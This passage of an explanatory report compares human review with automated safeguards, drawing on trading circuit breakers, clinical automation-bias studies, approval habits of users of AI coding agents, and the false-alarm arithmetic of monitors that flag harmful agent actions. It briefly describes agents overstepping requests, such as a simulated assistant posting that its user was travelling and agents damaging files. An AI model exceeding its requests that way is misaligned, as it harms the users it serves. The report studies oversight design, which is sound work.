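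AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so Article 14's human oversight requirements do not apply to it. Like Article 14, the trading rules require monitoring and competent staff, but they also set hard limits that block an excessive order whether or not anybody understands why the algorithm produced it. Hard limits are therefore particularly useful for AI systems whose decisions are difficult to explain.

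### Setting limits and restarting

People are better suited to setting limits in advance and deciding when a stopped system can restart than to stopping a fast failure in progress. Both tasks leave time to think and to ask a colleague. Within 11 days of its mistake, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on whole baskets in London, cut the limit for single stocks from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. None of these changes required quick reactions, and the same staff could have made them years earlier.

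People can make poor decisions even when they have time. People also set the $2 billion limit and decided to leave the price control at 15%. A hard limit works only as a soft warning if traders can change it whenever it gets in their way. The PRA found that traders at Citigroup had changed a maximum-value setting in another system 985 times in about a year without the approval that the bank's policy required.

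There is less evidence on restarts, and the clearest example is of one that went wrong. On 20 August 2013 a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 options orders to exchanges before the market opened, all priced at $1. Goldman's circuit breakers, which blocked outgoing messages when they became too frequent, worked. But the SEC (2015) found that an employee lifted several of the blocks, and that Goldman had not properly explained its policy on circuit breakers to the staff responsible for them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee thought he had the authority to lift them and that nobody objected.

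Goldman's staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* (2015). The firm faced a possible loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after exchanges cancelled some trades and adjusted the prices of others. The software had stopped the failure in time, but a person restarted trading without finding out why the software had stopped it. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring whoever restarts a system to record what caused the stop and a second person to approve the restart.

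These cases probably make human intervention look worse than it is. Regulators publish accounts of failures that became expensive, and a trader who switches off a runaway program within a minute is unlikely to appear in one. Such programs were fairly common even in 2012. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people across the industry. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one algorithm running out of control. Few of those incidents became famous. Staff may have stopped some of them quickly, but the interviews do not show how many.

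Firms might leave out automatic controls that they know to be useful, because checking an order takes time. In the same interviews, most of the firms that built their own trading systems said they applied fewer checks to some strategies so that their orders would arrive sooner. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange to catch mistakes, although exchanges' checks did not stop all of them. One firm added extra checks after an algorithm ran out of control, and a bug in those checks caused a second incident. The Chicago Fed recommended automatic controls at every stage of a trade, with people overseeing the process.

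Hard limits are easier to set in trading than in most other fields, because every order has a price and a size. An operator could set similar limits on an AI agent that makes payments or deletes files, because dollars and files can be counted. An agent that writes emails would be much harder to limit. A cap of 50 messages an hour would contain a runaway program, but it wouldn't stop a single message that reveals a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

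## Can people check decisions carefully at high volume?

Extra staff do little against a program that fails within seconds, but they can help when the trouble is the number of decisions. The staff time an operator needs is

reviewer hours = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, checking every one for two minutes would take about 33,300 hours, or some 4,200 people working eight-hour days. At 30 seconds per check, it would still take about 1,040 people. Checking a random 1% for two minutes each would take only 42 people, but would leave 990,000 decisions a day unchecked.

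Whether 4,200 reviewers are worth their wages depends on how many errors they correct and how many they add. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a right one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 1% of the million decisions are wrong, which makes 10,000 errors a day before any review.

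| Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 2,990 |
| 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 11,900 |
| 14% | 0.1% | 1,400 | 990 | 9,590 |
| 14% | 1% | 1,400 | 9,900 | 18,500 |

In the second row, the reviewers correct four in five errors and leave 99% of the correct decisions unchanged, yet the operator ends up with more errors than before. That may still be acceptable if the errors they add are milder than the ones they correct, such as a delayed payment instead of a stolen one. Reviewers do reject good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic recommendations, reports that judges often override them, but that only a subset of judges do better than the algorithm.

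### How often reviewers catch a mistake

The 14% in the table is close to a real result. In manual mode, Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer, asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

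The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it ran the test to support replacing human approval with software. But the command was meant to be obvious, and testers would often have missed it even with a catch rate several times higher.

Experts with years of training also make mistakes when they are given wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion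 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, where their checking was most needed.

Training people in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with sound advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted gap of 14 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the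 gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Advice can also make people less useful without making them less accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge material such as factual claims and plans that an AI agent might carry out, and took the most common answer from each group of three. Unaided groups were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. When the model was wrong, these groups were right 36.7% of the time.

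Some people instead saw up to three candidate answers from the model, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell to 20.6%. Accuracy dropped similarly with a second form of help, in which the model split up the task and filled in most of the parts. Shi and colleagues' comparison was observational, so it did not establish that the help caused these drops. Still, the pattern matters for judging reviewers by their average score, because a reviewer who agrees with the model whenever it is wrong adds nothing as a safeguard.

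### When people improve the result

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult software that scored the child's risk of removal into foster care from 1 to 20. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families.

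The teams did not simply follow the score, which drew on past welfare records. They also knew what the caller had just reported. Grimon and Mills infer from notes of the teams' discussions that, with the score, the teams did not have to dig through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

This trial measured actual injuries to children, so it deserves more weight than a test with invented cases. People with the software did better than people without it. Grimon and Mills also estimate, using a statistical model, that people with the software did better than the software would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the software decide.

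### Why attention fails

Poor review has at least four causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Automation bias is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. The experts kept to their first judgement in most of the 560 assessments, but switched sides in 67. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of the total. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong, because the AI was right in many of the 560.

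Declining vigilance means that attention fades during a long watch in which little happens. In the Anthropic test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Fading attention would explain the drop, but so would a habit of clicking "yes", and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Habitual approval develops when nearly every request turns out to be harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings at once may have been an example. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence of habitual approval, since most requests are safe and deserve approval. The contrast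 with plans is stronger evidence, though users may reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because they see any danger in it.

Operators also lose skill, but more slowly. Bainbridge described this irony of automation in a 1983 paper on industrial plants. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also doubted that anyone could watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

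None of the experiments above could detect a loss of skill, because they did not follow reviewers for the years it would take to develop. The case here that reviewers lose skill rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on accidents such as Air France Flight 447. The reasoning is persuasive, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how fast its own reviewers will decline.

### How people supervise AI agents

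AI agents generate many approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 720 went beyond the restricted area in which Codex may act freely, and in manual mode each would have waited for a person's approval. At ten seconds each, approving them would take two hours.

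Many users avoid checking each action. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at least once turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking before it ran shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they move from approving its actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring it and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working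 to when it stops.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). This suggests they were monitoring whether the work was going well, and they might still miss a harmful command in work that appears to be going smoothly.

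Interrupting an AI also requires someone to be present while it works. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked for something that would take a person over an hour.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 28.6% of OpenAI employees managed five or more agents at once at some point each week, and that a user at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work a day. Someone who spent eight hours a day only watching that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it.

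These figures cover two companies' products, mostly in software development, and the habits are changing fast. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default for most of its non-enterprise plans, so many new Claude Code users will never form the habit of approving each step.

### What improves review

The obvious remedy, sending people fewer requests, can backfire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

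The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided every request. Yan didn't establish why, but perhaps people feel protected once they have set rules. Recruitment was also not fully random, since Yan later added people to the rules group alone. The experiment at least shows that an operator cannot assume people will give the remaining requests the attention that rules save.

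The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most requests in current products show only a bare command on one line, and describes approving a whole plan as an alternative. A request that stated the consequence, such as "this will delete 4,000 photographs", would be better still.

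Reviewers also do better with evidence than with a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own conclusion, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. The social workers in the child protection trial also had their own information to weigh against the score.

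An operator can estimate the catch rate it needs for the formula by planting known errors, one of the measures Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If reviewers find 27 of 200 planted errors, they are catching 13.5% of errors, give or take five points. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. It shows that planted errors can expose weak review, but not that they make reviewers more careful.

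The effects of time and authority are harder to assess. The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers sufficient time, and the pathology experiment offers some support for this. Time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. People in these experiments could generally reject the advice without upsetting a manager. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, with its volume targets, had less freedom. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well review works in a real office.

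### Bad design or a human limit?

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on the people, the technology and the organisation together, so a poor result from one arrangement doesn't show that others would fail. Goldenfein's objection to stylised experiments supports the same reply.

The evidence partly supports them. Shi and colleagues found that unaided groups of three judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but divided attention may partly explain the gap. Shi's participants only had to judge the item in front of them, while the testers met the dangerous command in the middle of other work.

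But the arrangements that work best also use the most staff time. If three people each spent two minutes on every decision, a million decisions a day would require 12,500 reviewers. Teams of five, as in the child protection trial, would require about 20,800. Better design can raise the catch rate, but often by making each review take longer, so the only way left to reduce staff time is to have people review a smaller share of decisions.

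Checking a small share of decisions might be enough in some settings. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents running on its models appeared irreversible. Its own model classified the actions, and reversible actions can also do serious harm. But if the same share applied to the million decisions, about 170 people working in teams of five could spend two minutes on each of the 8,000 irreversible ones. The operator would still have to find those 8,000 without having people read all million.

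## Can software do the stopping and the reviewing?

An operator that wants people to check only its irreversible actions needs software to identify those actions. The same software could block them, or even decide appeals against the blocks. People would then set the rules in advance, and software would enforce them at machine speed. Stock exchanges have handled sudden price falls this way for years.

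### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid fears about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints a summary of the official investigation.

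High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the E-Minis and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so under the rule the fund company's program sold faster, even though few lasting buyers had arrived. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price fell by more than 5%, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in E-Minis for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that the software is meant to prevent stop orders from setting each other off. Many investors leave these orders to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The software therefore checks whether the waiting stop orders would trade too far from the current price, which for E-Minis meant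 more than six index points, or about 0.6%. If so, it pauses trades but still lets traders enter, change or cancel orders.

Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. Nobody watching a screen could have spotted the danger, ordered a halt and lifted it within five seconds.

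One episode cannot prove that the halt caused the recovery. The software halts trading when prices are already extreme, and they might have rebounded anyway. CME Group, which runs the exchange, also had an interest in praising its own safeguard. But the official investigators agreed that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to pause after large price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than two minutes after the futures had started to recover, shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

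Lee, Cheng and Koh suggest in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”?* that safeguards made the crash worse by acting at different times in different markets. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, for example, orders probably moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The paper relies partly on computer simulations, which cannot settle what happened that day, but CME Group also blamed mismatched safeguards. An operator that pauses one AI agent should also check where the agent's waiting work will go.

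### How price bands work now

Within weeks, US regulators approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing the pause with limit up-limit down (LULD), a system that stops trades outside a moving price band. The table applies the LULD Plan's rules to a large company's share that has averaged $25 over the past five minutes.

| Step | What happens | Example |
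|---|---|---|
| Set a reference price | Software averages the last five minutes of trades, and updates the figure when it would change by at least 1% | $25 |
| Set the band | Software adds and subtracts 5% for most large companies, or 10% for most smaller ones | $23.75 to $26.25 |
| Block | Exchanges prevent trades outside the band | Nobody can sell at $23.50 |
| Wait | A 15-second "limit state" begins if the lowest asking price falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top | The cheapest seller asks $23.75, but the best bid is $23.50 |
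| Continue or pause | Trading continues if traders fill or cancel every order at the limit in time. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all markets | A buyer pays $23.75, or trading stops |
| Reopen | The listing exchange holds an auction, which matches waiting orders at a single price | Trading restarts with a new band |

The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and they double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day.

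The 15-second wait prevents many needless pauses. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites evidence that more than 90% of limit states end in under five seconds. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. If people made these decisions, they would face nearly 390 each trading day, with 15 seconds for each.

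The evidence on price bands is mixed. The SEC concluded that they reduced extreme, temporary price swings more than the earlier pauses had. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found fewer pauses in large companies' shares but more in smaller ones, and no overall drop in cancelled trades. The exchanges had reported fewer cancellations, but they counted all of a share's cancelled trades in one day as a single event. Moise and Flaherty also found that prices tended to return to the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of orders, when trades at the going price would have been unfair to someone.

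### More than a thousand halts in one day

The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when US share prices plunged at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets, often shares, and themselves trade like a share.

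A fund's price normally follows the value of the shares it holds. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand, and by 9:35 only 38% of its S&P 500 companies had started trading, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of an SEC research note. Traders then had trouble valuing funds that held shares of the other companies. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also volatile, and Nasdaq opens electronically at 9:30.

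Many funds halted again soon after they reopened. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 halted at least once. Of those 90, 16 halted only once and 50 halted more than four times, including one that halted 11 times. Each halt lasted at least five minutes, so investors could not trade those 50 funds for at least 25 minutes in total. When a fund reopened at a poor price, the software set the next price band around that price, so a move back towards a sensible value could trigger another halt.

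Trading in one large S&P 500 fund halted twice. Between the halts, the gap between the fund's best buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for two rival funds that tracked the same index. This comparison doesn't show whether the halts scared traders away or happened because the fund's market was already in worse condition.

Meanwhile, the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. It stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, but the official index fell by only 5.2%, probably because it still used the previous trading day's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. At live prices, the holdings of the largest S&P 500 fund were down 8%. The software followed its rules both when it repeatedly halted funds and when it left the whole market open, but it used poor prices both times.

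### Repairing the rules

Exchanges and regulators have revised the bands several times. In 2016 they changed how the software chose its first reference price when a share opened without a trade, and the number of pauses then dropped significantly. Trading sometimes restarted before the new bands were available, a problem that Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules* calls the "leaky band" syndrome. From November 2017, every market had to wait for the listing exchange's auction before trading restarted. If the auction needs more time, the range of prices it allows gradually widens.

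In 2019 the SEC made the system permanent and approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, when a disproportionate share of mistaken trades occurred. It accepted the risk that limit states in those minutes could quadruple, as past data suggested, though the exchanges expected traders to adjust. Narrower bands prevent more trades at absurd prices but also interrupt more genuine price changes, so no setting avoids both problems.

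The latest change prepares for overnight trading, which the exchanges planned to start in December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes price bands of about 20% that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the SEC has since approved them. The bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish important news before the market opens, and a band based on the previous day's prices could keep a share from reaching its new value. The exchanges will study overnight trading and then propose a permanent version. People therefore still play a large part in this automatic system, but their work is to study past halts and adjust the rules.

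### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

A circuit breaker could cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, and their sales could push the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Research on short halts mostly finds that traders don't rush to trade before a halt. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two major European markets. As prices approached the threshold, trading slowed and falling prices began to recover, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the threshold. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also found that traders tended to hold back before the four US market-wide halts of March 2020, though its members have an interest in defending circuit breakers.

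*The magnet effect of price limits*, by contrast, found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Taiwan's limits cap how far a price can move in a day, so a buyer who misses out may have to wait until the next day. That gives traders more reason to hurry than a pause of a few minutes would.

Even short halts have drawbacks. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after the March 2020 halts, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of shares that had fallen heavily. Short pauses look worthwhile when waiting does little harm. They look harder to justify when a benefits agency automatically pauses payments, because its claimants need the money.

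### Why rare harms make alarms unreliable

Price bands are easier to automate than most oversight, because software can check exactly whether a price is outside a band. Whether an action is harmful is a matter of judgment, so software that flags harmful actions will sometimes be wrong. If harm is rare, most of the flags will be false even when the software is quite accurate.

Suppose AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

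| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if *s* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = (*s* × *d*) ÷ (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

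Catching every harmful action would add only five real alarms, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make nearly half of all alarms real. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 83% of the monitor's alarms would be real if 5% of the actions were harmful. An accuracy figure from a test with many harmful examples can therefore mislead an operator whose agents rarely do harm.

The monitor still saves a lot of work. At two minutes per check, 42 people could review the 10,094 alarms in a day, while reviewing every action would take about 4,200 people. But those 42 people would see about 105 false alarms for every real one, and that sort of work teaches people to click "approve". If they did no better than the testers who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, they would stop only 13 of the 95 harmful actions. Monitors of AI agents have also had gaps, so a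 95% catch rate may be optimistic.

### Block the action or alert a person?

The operator could skip the human check and block every flagged action. This would stop all 95 harmful actions, but also 9,999 harmless ones. Blocking is worthwhile if the average harm prevented is more than about 105 times the average cost of a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs $1, because an agent has to find another way to do a routine task, the average harm must exceed about $105. If it costs $1,000 in lost business, the average harm must exceed about $105,000.

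Another option is to hold each flagged action until a person has checked it. Reviewers who caught 80% of the harmful actions and approved 99% of the harmless ones would stop 76 harmful actions and wrongly block about 100 harmless ones. That is far better for the people affected by false alarms, as long as the action can wait and the reviewers stay alert. A two-minute delay is usually acceptable for a bulk email but often too long for a trading order.

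The operator could also let the action go ahead and send an alert. This suits actions that people can easily reverse. If an action is fast and harmful, the alert may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Citigroup's monitoring team, for example, sent its email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

A second monitor could reduce the number of false alarms people see. If it had the same accuracy and checked only the 10,094 flagged actions, it would pass on about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But this works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, because a near-copy of the first would tend to flag the same harmless actions.

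### Software that decides appeals

Appeals raise the same problem, because software that reviews an appeal may repeat the mistake that led to it. The main attraction of software review is speed. An answer within seconds could have spared Camille Hanson a week of waiting, and would matter even more to a candidate five days from an election.

Conflicting accounts of Hanson's case show that it is not always clear now whether a person or software decides an appeal. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency arranged for Google software to draft rulings on benefit appeals, which a human referee would check. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

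The danger of repeated errors is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test. Take the platform that suspends 100,000 accounts a day, 5,000 of them wrongly, and receives 1,000 justified appeals. Suppose that its reviewing software would judge 95% of all suspensions correctly and that the appealed cases are typical.

| Share of the original errors that the reviewer repeats | Accuracy on all suspensions | Justified appeals granted | Justified appeals refused |
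|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| 50% | 95% | 500 | 500 |
| 80% | 95% | 200 | 800 |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the original system. In the last row, the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original system, so a wrongly suspended user has no chance of winning an appeal. The operator can tell these cases apart only by testing the reviewer on decisions already known to be wrong.

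People tend to make different mistakes from software, but in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, participants who saw the AI model's suggested answers caught fewer of its errors. That gives an agency like Nevada's some reason to have referees form their own view before they read a draft ruling.

A different model may help, though two models trained on similar data can share a weakness. New information may help more. On 24 August 2015, a second program using the same outdated closing prices would have wrongly confirmed that the S&P 500 had fallen by only 5.2%. Revealing the error required live prices. In an appeal, the new information might be a user's evidence that hackers wrote a post. Reviewing software is of little use if it cannot consider that evidence.

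An operator could also let software grant appeals but leave refusals to people. In the second row of the table, the software would restore 500 wrongly suspended accounts within seconds. It would also restore about 25 accounts that deserved suspension, out of 950 unjustified appeals. People would decide the remaining 1,425 appeals, which would take about 90 reviewers instead of 120. The software could restore more accounts that deserved suspension once fraudsters learned which explanations it accepts, so staff would need to check a sample of the accounts it restored.

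## Can the harm be undone?

Software could restore a wrongly suspended account within seconds of an appeal, but nothing can make a leaked medical file private again. Appeals can therefore replace real-time control only to the extent that they can restore what the affected person lost.

| Kind of redress | Example | What it may leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reversal | A platform restores an account with its posts and followers | Business lost during the suspension |
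| Compensating action, which offsets something that nobody can literally undo | An agency sends a correction to everyone who received a false report | Decisions people made before they read the correction |
| Money for a loss | A platform pays for a week of missed sales | Losses that are hard to prove or price |
| None that works | A stranger has read someone's medical file | The loss of privacy itself |

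One mistake may call for several remedies. If Meta had granted Camille Hanson's appeal after a week, it could have restored her accounts, told her followers that she had broken no rule, and paid her for the lost business. Customers who had found another teacher in the meantime might still not have come back.

### Cancelling trades after the 2010 crash

Stock exchanges can reverse a completed trade, which returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. After markets closed on 6 May 2010, exchange officials decided to reverse trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told Congress that this affected 286 securities (*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, 2010).

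The table shows how the rule would treat people who sold a share that had traded at $40 at 2:40 and soon returned to that price.

| Sale price | Fall from $40 | Result | Seller's loss per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | Almost 100% | Cancelled | None |
| $16 | 60% | Cancelled | None |
| $17 | 57.5% | Stands | $23 |
| $30 | 25% | Stands | $10 |

The seller at $17 got a slightly better price than the seller at $16 but ended up $23 a share worse off. Real investors faced the same cutoff. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 37% at worst, so even people who sold at the lowest price got no relief.

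The one-cent trades were the easiest to justify cancelling. Schapiro thought they probably involved "stub quotes", placeholder offers that trading firms enter at absurd prices and never expect anyone to accept. Cancelling such a trade took away a windfall the buyer had not sought. Schapiro also thought human involvement would probably have prevented these sales, which supports real-time control.

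Other buyers had more to lose. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 and sold them a minute later at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, so the trader owes 1,000 shares that he doesn't have. Buying them at $40 leaves him with a loss of $10,000 instead of a profit of $15,000. Yet a collapsing market needs buyers, and he bought when hardly anyone else would. Traders who expect this treatment have a reason not to buy during the next crash, so prices could fall even further.

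An exchange can reduce the problem by changing the price of a trade instead of cancelling it, as exchanges did with some of Goldman's mistaken options trades in 2013. If it raised the price of the trader's purchase from $15 to $20, he would still make $10,000 and the original seller would recover $5,000. But someone has to choose the new price, and the two sides will want different prices.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

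Officials chose the 60% cutoff only after the crash, so nobody who traded that afternoon could have known which trades would be canceled. Four days later, Schapiro met the heads of six markets, and they agreed that the standards for mistaken trades had to be clear to everyone.

The later rules tied cancellation to the circuit breakers for individual shares. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* puts the cutoff at 10% beyond the breaker's trigger price for shares priced at $25 or less, 5% for shares up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. If the breaker for a $40 share triggers at $36, the exchange would cancel sales at $34.20 or below. Under the 2010 standard, it would have cancelled only sales at $16 or below.

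Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 tested whether officials would keep to the rules when a large firm was in trouble. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange examined unusual trades in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six smaller ones. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. The exchange let trades stand in Harley-Davidson, which fell 12%, and Abercrombie & Fitch, which rose 9%.

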